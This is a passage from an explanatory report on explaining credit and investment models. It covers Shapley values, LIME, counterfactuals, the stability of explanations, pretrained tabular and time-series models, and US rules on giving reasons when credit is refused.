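risk = 2 + 5.5C + 6.5M

It also predicts 14% for this applicant, with the same Shapley values of 5.5 and 6.5. But it predicts 7.5% for someone with high card use alone and 8.5% for someone with a missed payment alone, where the black box predicts 5% and 6%. The applicant's explanation is the same for both models because Shapley values split the black box's 5-point interaction equally between the two inputs.

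A lender could still find the interaction by comparing applicants. In the black box, high card use gets 5.5 points for someone who has also missed a payment but only 3 points for someone who has not. In the additive model, it gets 5.5 points for both. The applicant sees only one explanation, so they cannot make this comparison.

The values also depend on the baseline and the scale. If the four groups are the same size and the baseline is the average prediction of 6.75%, the applicant's values fall to about 3.4 and 3.9 points. On the z scale of logistic regression, with the 2% case as the baseline again, they are 0.94 and 1.13. The interaction nearly vanishes on that scale, so these values leave out almost nothing.

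### How SHAP estimates the values

Exact calculation is slow, since 20 inputs form 1,048,576 sets. v(S) is also hard to compute because most trained models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced a family of solutions called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and proved that only one way of dividing a prediction into a sum of input effects has a certain set of desirable properties.

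SHAP fills in the missing inputs with values from other cases and averages the resulting predictions. Ideally, those values would come from people who resemble the applicant on the remaining inputs. *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (Brigo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes two common shortcuts. One ignores the correlations between inputs, so it may combine a poor applicant's income with a rich borrower's card limit. The other replaces each missing input with its average, which is safe only if the inputs are uncorrelated and the model is linear.

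Different versions of SHAP suit different models. Kernel SHAP works for any model. It tries a sample of the possible sets of features and fits a weighted regression to the results. Tree SHAP calculates the values for each tree separately and adds them up. This is quick because it explains the trees' total score, whereas the hardness results of Bassan and colleagues concern the outcome of a vote. Deep SHAP works backwards through a neural network layer by layer, which is fast but approximate.

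### Fitting a straight line near one applicant

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, explains one prediction with a small linear model. The computer makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs the black box on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original. It then looks for the linear model g that minimizes

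Σ (weight of copy) × (black box's output − g's output)² + (penalty for complexity)

The coefficients of g are the explanation. They show roughly how the prediction would respond to small changes in each input.

The explanation depends on how far the copies spread. Suppose predicted risk is flat until debt payments reach 30% of income, then climbs steeply. For an applicant at 28%, a narrow spread gives debt a coefficient of about zero, while a wide one gives it a large coefficient. Both coefficients describe the model correctly over some range, but the applicant would draw opposite conclusions.

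LIME also picks the copies at random, so running it twice on the same case can produce different explanations. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two measures of this instability and try them on credit data. A lender can use the measures to check an explanation before relying on it.

### Finding a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have led to a different decision. The computer searches for the applicant x′ that is closest to the real applicant x and that the lender would approve:

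minimize distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ cut-off

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 7%. The applicant with both warning signs has a predicted risk of 14%, and could get approval by clearing the missed payment, which lowers the prediction to 5%, or by reducing card use, which lowers it to 6%. Someone who subtracted each Shapley value from 14% would expect risks of 7.5% and 8.5% and wrongly conclude that neither change was enough.

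Even a true counterfactual describes only one route to approval, and there may be dozens. Which one the computer finds depends on how distance is defined, including whether an extra $5,000 of income counts as a bigger change than using 10% less of a card limit. Without further rules, the search may also return a route that requires the applicant to be ten years older. The advice holds only while the lender keeps the same model, and the lender may have replaced it by the time the applicant has saved enough to clear a debt.

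### Training a readable copy

A global surrogate is a readable model that an analyst trains to imitate the black box. The analyst trains it like any other model, but on the black box's predictions instead of what borrowers actually did. The analyst then measures its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the black box's, on new applicants.

A surrogate with high average fidelity can still make consistent errors. If the four groups in the default example are the same size, the best additive surrogate accounts for 92% of the variation in the black box's predictions but, as before, understates the risk of both the safest and the riskiest borrowers. A decision tree with four leaves would copy this black box perfectly, so the choice of surrogate matters as much as the training.

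### Splitting currency forecasts into parts

An investor may want to know whether a black box is doing anything that a linear regression could not. Li, Turkington and Yazdani (2020), in *Beyond the Black Box*, developed a way to find out while working at the research arm of State Street, a large US bank. It starts from partial dependence, which is the average prediction when an analyst sets one input to a chosen value for every case in the data and leaves the other inputs alone. Repeating this for many values gives a curve. The analyst fits a straight line to the curve and calculates three quantities:

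linear effect = average distance between the line and its own average

nonlinear effect = average distance between the curve and the line

interaction effect = average distance between the joint effect of two inputs and the sum of their separate curves

The effects are in the units of the forecast. In the default example with equal groups, the linear effects are 2.75 points for card use and 3.25 points for a missed payment, and the interaction effect is 1.25 points. Unlike the Shapley values for one applicant, this summary shows that card use and a missed payment interact.

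Li and colleagues applied the method to monthly returns on every pairing of ten major currencies from 1990 to March 2019. They trained a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on five inputs, including the gap in interest rates between the two countries and a measure of turbulence in currency markets. In all three models, the linear effects had almost the same relative sizes and the largest interaction was the same. The models favoured currencies with high interest rates in calm markets, a well-known strategy called the carry trade. In very turbulent markets they did the reverse, a pattern that an experienced currency trader would recognise.

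The researchers also traced profits to each part of the forecast by building portfolios from the linear part alone, then adding the other parts in turn. In 2002, interactions between pairs of inputs would have caused a large loss in all three models, but interactions among three or more inputs cancelled it. A manager who looked only at the pairs would have misunderstood that year's trades.

The table shows annual return divided by risk:

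| Model | Training data, 1990–2015 | Test data, 2016–March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Boosted trees | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 1.08 | 0.95 |

Boosted trees and the network lost almost all of their large advantage on new data. Just over three years is too short to prove that the interactions had stopped working, but the result shows that an explanation can correctly describe what a model learned, and seem sensible to an expert, even if the pattern adds little to future returns.

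### Whether similar models get similar explanations

*Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023), a Bank of England working paper, reports a test of whether models that make nearly the same predictions also have matching explanations. Kumar and colleagues trained many neural networks on the Taiwanese credit card data, varying only details such as the number of units, the speed of learning and the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. They then compared the networks' predictions and Deep SHAP values.

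Similarity between pairs of networks, scaled from 0 for the least similar pair to 100 for the most similar, averaged 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations after adjusting for different settings. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers scaled predictions and explanations separately, so a score of 50 may not mean the same amount of disagreement on both. Changing the seed also lowered similarity more for predictions (8.3 points) than for explanations (3.9 points).

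The rankings of inputs are more worrying because they varied so much between networks. The latest month's repayment status was the most important input in 34% of the networks and the least important in another 34%. The customer's sex was the most important input in about a tenth of them. Kumar and colleagues warn that a developer could train many networks and submit the one with the most acceptable explanation. Logistic regression, by contrast, gave almost the same coefficients every time, which is expected because its training normally has a single best solution.

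However, some of the networks may have been poor models that had learned little, which would leave little to explain. The researchers compared rankings among networks that were right about more than 78% of customers, but a model that always predicted repayment would have been right about 77.9%.

Boosted trees were much steadier on the same data. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models that differed only in their seeds, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781, and ranked each model's 79 inputs by total SHAP value. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models, and overall agreement between the rankings was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

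That figure is partly due to the many nearly empty columns that always rank near the bottom. One of them records an eight-month payment delay in April, which only two of the 30,000 customers had. That column could matter greatly for those two and still come last in the total. Agreement was poor in the middle of the list, where an indicator for carrying a balance in August ranged from 15th to 61st place. Lin and Wang did not test whether the models would give an individual customer the same reasons, which is what a refused applicant would care about.

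The problem could be worse when defaults are rare. A lender with 10,000 loans and a default rate of 1% has only 100 defaulters to learn from, so a few unusual cases could change both the model and its explanations. There is little direct evidence on this. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations on German credit records without balancing the numbers of good and bad borrowers. Scores ranged from 0.64 for one type of boosted trees to 0.79 for a random forest, where higher is more stable. On a telecoms dataset, all scores were at least 0.80. But the German data cover only 1,000 borrowers, 30% of them bad risks, so the lower scores may be due to the small sample. Lenders often add artificial defaulters to the training data when defaults are rare, but Lin and Wang did not, because doing so might make SHAP values inaccurate.

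Even when explanations are unstable, each may be right about its own network, because two networks can reach similar predictions in different ways, like the earlier models that relied on either income or card limits. Kumar and colleagues could not tell how much of the variation came from the networks and how much from SHAP's approximations. Either way, a lender should not treat one model's explanation as a fact about why people default.

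### A test on option prices

Brigo and colleagues chose a problem where theory indicates what the explanation should be. The Heston model, published in 1993, extends Black–Scholes by letting the variance v of a share's returns change at random:

dS = √v S dW₁

dv = κ(θ − v) dt + σ√v dW₂

Here S is the share price, and dW₁ and dW₂ are random shocks with correlation ρ. The variance starts at v₀ and tends to return to θ at speed κ, while σ controls how much it jumps about. (Interest rates are zero in this version.)

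The researchers generated 10,000 sets of these five parameters and calculated option prices for each. They then trained two neural networks to infer the parameters from 88 prices, expressed as volatilities. One was an ordinary network that connects every unit to every unit in the next layer. The other was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, which detects patterns in small patches of its input.

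LIME did badly because the options it marked as important seemed to be scattered at random and could change from run to run. Shapley values did much better for the ordinary network, giving two results that agree with theory. The network's estimate of v₀, today's variance, relied most on options that expire soon and have a fixed price near the current share price. Its estimates of ρ and σ relied on options with fixed prices further away, which determine the slope and curve of the volatility smile.

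For the convolutional network, the Shapley values for v₀ also highlighted options with distant expiry dates, which should matter less. This network's average error on v₀ was 6.5%, compared with 1.1% for the ordinary network, so the explanation seems to have revealed a weakness in the convolutional one.

Brigo and colleagues conclude that "global" methods such as Shapley values are more reliable than "local" ones such as LIME. The labels are a little misleading, because the researchers calculated both for single predictions and then averaged the results over 1,500 cases. The test is also less strict than it sounds, because theory indicates roughly which options should matter but does not supply the correct Shapley values for a particular network. Very different Heston parameters can produce similar prices, so even a good network may have more than one reasonable way to infer the parameters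 from prices.

### Why an attribution may not show the direction of an effect

Lowering an input with a positive Shapley value does not always lower a refused applicant's predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that positive attributions have this limitation under any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, in a model with no interactions, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case. The theorem does not cover LIME.

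Suppose a model predicts risk from card use alone. Its average prediction is 8%, and it predicts 10% for an applicant who uses half their card limit. Completeness requires the attribution for card use to be 2 percentage points, the difference between the two. The attribution is the same whether predicted risk rises or falls with card use around that level, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether using less of their limit would lower their predicted risk.

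The general proof extends this idea. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. They can then build one model where risk rises and another where it falls, with the same attribution. Anyone who tries to tell such models apart from the attribution alone faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule detects every falling model at least 80% of the time, it gets some rising models right at most 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing "falling" at random with 80% probability.

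The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include cases outside the small range the user is asking about, which it nearly always does. The model type must also be flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and follow different straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models cannot. The predictions of boosted trees change in steps, so they do not meet the exact condition, although the one-input example applies to them too. A monotonic constraint removes the problem for the input it covers, because it fixes the direction of that input's effect in advance.

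This is a worst-case result, so SHAP could still work well on the models people train in practice. To check, the researchers trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used each explanation method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and methods that use the model's slope at the case being explained could do better.

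One way to explain a trained black box is to identify what the user wants to know and run the model repeatedly to answer it. If an applicant asks whether using less credit would help, the lender can lower that input and look at the new prediction. A counterfactual search works in much the same way.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, showing that separate attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving attributions to groups of inputs instead. In the loan default example, a lender could truthfully report that the two warning signs together add 12 points, without having to split their interaction.

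### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

If an explanation really describes a model, we should be able to predict the model's output from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They collected the SHAP values for each input across many training cases, averaged them within bands of the input's value to form a curve, and added up the curves to make a prediction for each new case. They did the same with LIME and used partial dependence curves unchanged. They fitted nothing except the overall average, so a good score had to come from the explanation.

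The researchers used 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks. The predictors built from SHAP accounted for 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, compared with 70% for partial dependence and 54% for LIME. LIME's curves often had useful shapes but were too flat, and rescaling them raised its score to 76%. When they shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, the score fell below zero, which confirms that the score depends on the explanation's content.

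They also measured how well the rebuilt predictors forecast the real outcomes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model with curves | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

None of this evidence is financial. AUC applies only to the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, which concern breast cancer, diabetes, heart disease, speech sounds, biodegradable chemicals, spam and the quality of red and white wine. Selbæk and Hammer left out the German credit data because most of its columns have only two values, so curves would be uninformative.

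Adding up partial dependence curves provably gives the best possible additive summary when the inputs are independent. SHAP did better on the real datasets because their inputs were correlated, but slightly worse on artificial data with independent inputs. So the best method for a lender may depend on how strongly its model's inputs are correlated.

The study also tested the scores that researchers use to judge explanations. Two common scores reward explanations that concentrate on a few inputs. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged an explanation, the original scored better on these measures only about a third of the time, so a short explanation may look clear and still be wrong.

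### How much infidelity is acceptable

Selbæk and Hammer answer Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations by arguing that the loss of fidelity can be measured and may be small. In their tests, the black boxes beat the additive model by 1.7 AUC points, and the SHAP curves forecast outcomes almost as well as the additive model did. A firm could therefore keep the more accurate model and still learn most of what it would have learned from the additive one.

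The reply is weaker than those numbers make it look. The AUC of 0.895 measures how well the SHAP curves predict outcomes, not how closely they match the black box, and they missed about a fifth of the variation in its output. Much of that fifth probably comes from interactions between variables, which additive curves cannot represent and which are also the most likely source of the black boxes' lead. If so, the curves explain only what an additive model could have done anyway, without the interactions that make the black box worth using.

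Still, a large bank might reasonably accept that, since two AUC points were worth about $12 per loan in the earlier example. The mismatch that Rao's theorem guarantees may not affect any real applicant. Post-hoc methods are therefore evidence against the strict version of the triangle, because they can give short, true reasons for single decisions made by a versatile and accurate black box. They support the milder claim that explaining a model requires giving something up, in this case fidelity instead of accuracy.

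How closely an explanation must match the model depends on its use. A risk manager who wants to know which inputs drive a portfolio's predicted losses can work with a summary that captures 80% of the variation in the model's predictions. But an explanation that matches the model well on average doesn't help a refused applicant if it is wrong in their case.

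## General-purpose models applied to financial data

Each model in the tests discussed so far does one job. Even the most flexible network for ranking shares cannot score a loan application, so those tests are weak evidence about versatility in the original sense. With a pretrained model, by contrast, a developer trains it on a huge collection of data, and many firms then use it for tasks the developer never saw. If breadth reduces accuracy, these models should be less accurate than models built for a single task.

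### Predicting from a table without refitting

TabPFN is a network for tables, pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). For each dataset, a computer picks a random rule that links inputs to outcomes, generates rows from it and hides some of the outcomes. The network receives the other rows and predicts the hidden outcomes. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors across all the datasets, and then the weights stay fixed.

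A lender gives the finished network a table D of past borrowers and their outcomes, plus the details x of a new applicant. The output approximates

p(default | x, D)

which is the probability of default given the applicant and the past borrowers, provided that the lender's data follow a rule like the synthetic ones. The lender fits nothing. An hour later it could give the same network a table of mortgages or card frauds.

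In the largest test on credit data, the newest of these models beat boosted trees. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans, with between 1,000 and 532,428 borrowers each. They also compared 27 methods on seven sets of defaulted loans, where the task was to predict the share of the debt that the lender would lose. They tuned the conventional models, but used the pretrained ones as supplied. CatBoost and LightGBM are programs for boosted trees, and TabICLv2 is a rival to TabPFN:

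| Model | Default (AUC) | Share of debt lost (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.537 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.487 |
| LightGBM | 0.747 | 0.454 |
| XGBoost | 0.725 | 0.451 |
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| TabPFN, first version | 0.703 | – |

TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of the 14 loan datasets, but the lead was small. Baesens and colleagues estimate a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better by more than one AUC point and a 43% probability that the two models are equivalent.

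The five-point lead over logistic regression probably overstates how far a transparent model would trail. Like the older benchmarks, the study did not group numeric inputs into bands, and it did not include a banded scorecard or an explainable boosting machine. The boosted trees may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers condensed the widest tables into at most 99 combinations of the original inputs, which tend to work poorly with trees, and XGBoost's low score suggests that 20 rounds of tuning were not always enough. They tested the models on randomly chosen borrowers rather than on borrowers from a later period.

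Pretraining helps most when a lender has little data. With samples of 750 borrowers, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank from 2.3 points to 0.9 with samples of 30,000 borrowers. The lead grew as the researchers removed defaulters from the data. When only one borrower in 400 defaulted, TabPFN-3 scored 0.718, logistic regression 0.689 and CatBoost 0.683.

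However, TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 sets of loans, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. A lender would have to correct TabPFN-3's probabilities before using them to set interest rates or reserves.

### Company failures and the choice of examples

The rows that a firm gives a pretrained model can matter as much as the choice of model. *V4FinBench* (2026) covers 1.1 million annual company reports from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia between 2006 and 2021. The task is to predict severe distress, defined as negative equity, negative operating earnings and a shortage of short-term assets, all in a company's final report. Fewer than four reports in 1,000 meet this definition.

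The researchers used an older TabPFN, which could take only 10,000 rows at a time in their set-up. A random selection of that size contains a few dozen distressed companies at most. They therefore tried a second selection with far more distressed companies and a representative sample of healthy ones. They also fine-tuned the network, which means continuing its training on data from the new task. The table gives AUCs on companies that the models had not seen:

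| Years ahead | Logistic regression | XGBoost | TabPFN, random rows | TabPFN, selected rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.941 | 0.911 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.861 | 0.908 |
| 3 | 0.826 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.888 |

At three years, selecting the rows improved TabPFN by 5.4 points, slightly more than the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. Fine-tuning on Central European data also improved the model's AUC on about 78,000 annual records of US companies, from 0.818 to 0.842. That test did not include boosted trees.

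A large language model did much worse on the same kind of data. Such a model learns to predict the next piece of text, so each company's accounts were written out as text, and Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned to answer yes or no to whether the company was in distress. For distress one year ahead, its AUC was 0.568, compared with 0.937 for XGBoost trained on the same companies. Even for the current year, when the accounts largely determine the answer, its AUC was 0.825, compared with 0.995 for XGBoost.

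Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and its 16,000 training examples included only about 50 distressed companies. Today's leading models might do far better. But XGBoost, which is designed for tables, was trained on the same 50 companies, and Llama's general knowledge of language did not make up for the difference in design.

### Forecasting returns with time-series models

Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM are pretrained to continue a series of numbers, whether it records electricity use, web traffic or share returns. Chronos divides the values by their average absolute value, sorts the results into numbered bins and predicts the next bin number much as a language model predicts the next word. For daily returns of 1%, −2%, 0.5% and −0.5%, the average absolute value is 1%, so the scaled values are 1, −2, 0.5 and −0.5. TimesFM cuts the series into short blocks and predicts the numbers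 in the next block directly, without using bins.

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested both on next-day returns for about 10,000 US shares from 2001 to 2023. Each model saw only a share's own past returns. The researchers compared the models as supplied, after fine-tuning on US returns, and after training from scratch on financial data alone. They turned the forecasts into portfolios much as Gu and colleagues did, but traded every day and gave all shares equal weight. These are the results with 512 days of past returns, before trading costs:

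| Model | Training | R² | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | US returns | −0.03% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, large | As supplied | −1.37% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, large | Fine-tuned | −1.89% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, small | US returns only | −0.59% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, 500 million parameters | As supplied | −2.80% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, 500 million parameters | Fine-tuned | −146.79% | −0.73 |
| TimesFM, 20 million parameters | US returns only | −14.75% | 3.61 |

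Versatility reduced accuracy here, partly because patterns learned from other kinds of data can be wrong for shares. Given only five days of returns, the supplied version of Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99, so it ranked shares in a consistently bad order. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that it was extending recent movements, whereas daily returns tend to reverse.

Training from scratch on financial data recovered most of the loss, even though the small Chronos has about a fifteenth as many parameters as the large one. Fine-tuning did not, at least with the developers' recommended settings. The best result in this comparison, a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, came from a small TimesFM trained on global share returns and on company characteristics such as size and profitability. CatBoost's ratio was 6.39. Replacing the characteristics with synthetic series brought similar gains, so varied training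 data seems to help as long as share returns are part of it.

An investor could not realistically earn these Sharpe ratios, because the portfolios trade every day and give small companies the same weight as large ones. When the researchers weighted companies by market value, CatBoost's ratio fell to 0.32 and the small Chronos model's fell to 1.04. With equal weights, some models still made money at a trading cost of 0.2%, but all the models reported lost money at 0.4%.

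Pretrained models look better when compared with weaker baselines. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026) forecast returns over 20 trading days for Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan and Meta, calculating returns in two ways to give ten tasks. Pretrained models beat neural networks trained on a single share in eight tasks. But only two results were significantly better than forecasting a return of zero every day, which is close to the flat forecast that minimising squared error produces when returns are nearly unpredictable. Networks trained on one share's history overfit easily, so pretraining may have helped in most of the eight tasks only by preventing bad forecasts.

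Some firms train one model for many financial tasks. Baesens and colleagues describe PRAGMA, which the financial company Revolut trained on its customers' banking histories and uses for credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks. Revolut reports large improvements on its own tests. PRAGMA needs banking records, so it is less versatile than a general-purpose model, but it is much more versatile than a model built for a single product.

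### When the test data may have been in the training data

A pretrained model's training data may contain the answers to a test. This is a particular danger in a backtest, which measures how a strategy would have performed in the past. Suppose a fund takes a language model trained on text up to 2025, gives it the 2007 accounts of several banks and asks which are in trouble. The training text contains thousands of articles about the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. A good answer could come from those articles, so it would not show how well the model predicts the next failure. Removing the banks' names helps, but the figures alone may be enough to identify them.

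Leakage can also affect time-series models, which do not process text. Rahimikia and colleagues warn that the public data used to train these models may overlap with the study's test years. The supplied versions of Chronos and TimesFM did badly anyway, so leakage cannot explain the main result. It is a bigger concern for the models that did well, such as Toto, a pretrained model that had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 without any financial training. An outsider cannot easily tell how much of that performance an investor could have earned at the time.

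The safest remedy is to train a new model for each test year using only earlier data. Rahimikia and colleagues did this for their finance-only models, training each design 23 times. Their work on time-series models took about 50,000 GPU-hours in total. Testing a model only on events after its training ended takes less computing but leaves a short record. A fund with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about 16 years of returns before its profits were likely to look statistically different from luck.

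Leakage is less of a risk with tables of loans, because most of the models that Baesens and colleagues tested were trained only on synthetic data. Two others were trained on real tables, but the researchers found little overlap with their own datasets, and neither model was among the leaders. Leakage can still happen indirectly with synthetic training data, because developers may try many versions of a model and release the one that does best on well-known public datasets, several of which are in the researchers' benchmark.

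### A prediction with two sources

A lender trains an ordinary credit model on data about past borrowers, then uses the trained weights and an applicant's details to predict the applicant's risk. TabPFN comes with weights pretrained by its supplier, and the lender gives it a table of past borrowers along with the applicant's details. Adding last month's borrowers to the table can therefore change an applicant's predicted risk without any retraining.

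This makes the reason for a refusal ambiguous. Suppose a lender has only 12 past borrowers with both high card use and a missed payment, and the model gives such an applicant a 14% risk. The figure may reflect those 12 borrowers' outcomes, or it may come mainly from the synthetic datasets, in which two bad signs together might often have been worse than either alone. In either case, Shapley values would divide the 14% between the applicant's inputs but would not show how much of it came from the lender's own data.

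A lender can investigate by removing the 12 borrowers from the table. If the prediction hardly changes, their outcomes had little effect on it. Baesens and colleagues recommend that validators, the staff who check a bank's models, test whether explanations stay stable when the table changes and whether they reflect local evidence or patterns from pretraining. They also want firms to record the exact weights, software and rows used for each prediction.

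Keeping such records is harder when the model runs on a supplier's computers. The supplier can change the weights or the software, and the lender may notice only that similar applicants now get different scores. The lender may also be unable to examine the training data. Rules on supplier models therefore matter more for general-purpose models than for a scorecard the lender built itself.

Pretrained models can also help produce explanations. Estimating Shapley values properly for correlated inputs normally requires fitting many extra models. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* instead uses TabPFN, which can handle a new prediction task without refitting. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains a pretrained model to produce Shapley values along with its predictions. Both approaches could save time, but the values would still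 not show how inputs interact, and the explanation would depend on a second black box.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can explain its answers in fluent sentences, which no boosted tree can do. However, its training text includes a great deal about lending, so it can write that a missed payment raised an applicant's risk because people often write this, even if the payment did not affect its answer.

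AlMarri (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, asked language models to predict loan defaults without any training on the task and to explain their predictions. The models identified important signs of risk but ranked the inputs differently from LightGBM. Their explanations often did not match the SHAP values calculated from their predictions.

The mismatch with LightGBM is weak evidence that the language models' explanations are false, because two models can rely on different inputs and both be explained correctly. The mismatch with the language models' own SHAP values is stronger evidence, although SHAP values can misrepresent what would happen if one input changed.

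A more direct test of a language model's explanation is to change the input it cites. If the explanation attributes a refusal to a missed payment, the lender can delete the missed payment from the application and run it again, several times if the answers vary. If the model still refuses every time, the missed payment was not decisive. The lender should also change inputs the explanation leaves out, such as the applicant's postcode. If that reverses the decision, the explanation omitted something important.

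Language models are more reliable at putting an existing explanation into words than at working one out themselves. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on LendingClub loans. When the prompt supplied a ranking of the credit model's inputs, from SHAP or from a regression's coefficients, the language models reproduced it reliably. When they had to explain the credit model unaided, their rankings agreed with the reference only to a limited extent. Geng and colleagues therefore recommend using language models to write up explanations rather than to find them.

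A language model can introduce new errors when it puts an explanation into words. In the earlier example, high card use had a Shapley value of 5.5 points for an applicant with both warning signs. A language model might write this up as "using less credit would lower your risk by 5.5 points", which is false because the black box's prediction would fall by 8 points, from 14% to 6%.

### Reading the network itself

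Some researchers try to avoid these problems by examining the numbers inside a network while it makes a prediction. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) tested TabPFN on data that followed simple formulas. For one formula, z = a × b + c, they trained a probe, a small model that estimates a chosen quantity from the network's internal numbers. The probe could recover a × b from the middle layers, although a × b was neither an input nor the final answer. This suggests that the network calculates the product first and then adds c.

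A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. The results for coefficients were also less encouraging. When Gupta and colleagues gave TabPFN many separate datasets, each with its own coefficients, a single probe could not read the coefficients across all of them. The probe succeeded only when they combined the datasets into one large one, and they suspect it was then recognising which part of the data a row came from. So the network seems to have no fixed place where a lender could look up the weight on missed payments.

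In 2024, Ashkan Golgoon, Khashayar Filom and Arjun Ravi Kannan studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, identified possible violations of US fair-lending law. They found that five of its 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words, played a significant role. This shows where some of the computation happens, but it does not explain the model's judgments in a way that a compliance officer could check.

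Researchers long believed that each neuron in a language model mixes several unrelated concepts, which was a major obstacle to interpreting these models. They therefore trained extra networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) suggests that this step is less necessary than it seemed, as it found that tracing a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. The paper uses this finding to build a method that traces an output back to individual neurons.

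This makes a network easier to trace, but a loan decision would still depend on how the network's parts combine, as it does in boosted trees. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 such neurons across 32 layers. Even if only one in a thousand mattered for a particular loan refusal, a lender would have to find about 459 neurons, work out how they affected one another, and confirm that changing them changes the decision. Arora and colleagues studied language models in general, not credit decisions.

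## What the law and supervisors require firms to explain

The explanation a lender must give depends on who asks for it, but the law does not require the lender to trace a network's neurons. A refused applicant can demand reasons for the decision, and "You missed a payment" may be enough. A bank's validators need evidence that a model works and suits its purpose. A supervisor needs assurance that model errors will not leave the bank short of capital, which the reasons for one refusal cannot provide.

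These duties fall mainly on banks and lenders. A fund that sells a company's shares does not owe the company any reasons.

### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, normally give a lender 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policy or a failing credit score is not enough, according to the passage of Regulation B quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

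The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explains these requirements in its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal factor, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

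The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In the earlier example with four default rates, a notice to someone with both warning signs could list only card use and missed payments. That notice would be true of both the black box and the additive model with the same Shapley values, so the lender does not have to reveal the interaction. It also does not have to give the direction of an effect, which Shapley values cannot reliably show.

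For scoring systems, the commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Here is a hypothetical case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
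|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 42 | 40 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 35 | 38 |

The applicant is 22 points short on card use and 20 points short on missed payments compared with people who narrowly passed. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 20 and 23 points, so missed payments ranks first instead of card use. The law allows both methods. If there are more factors than fit on the notice, the choice of method could determine which ones the applicant learns about.

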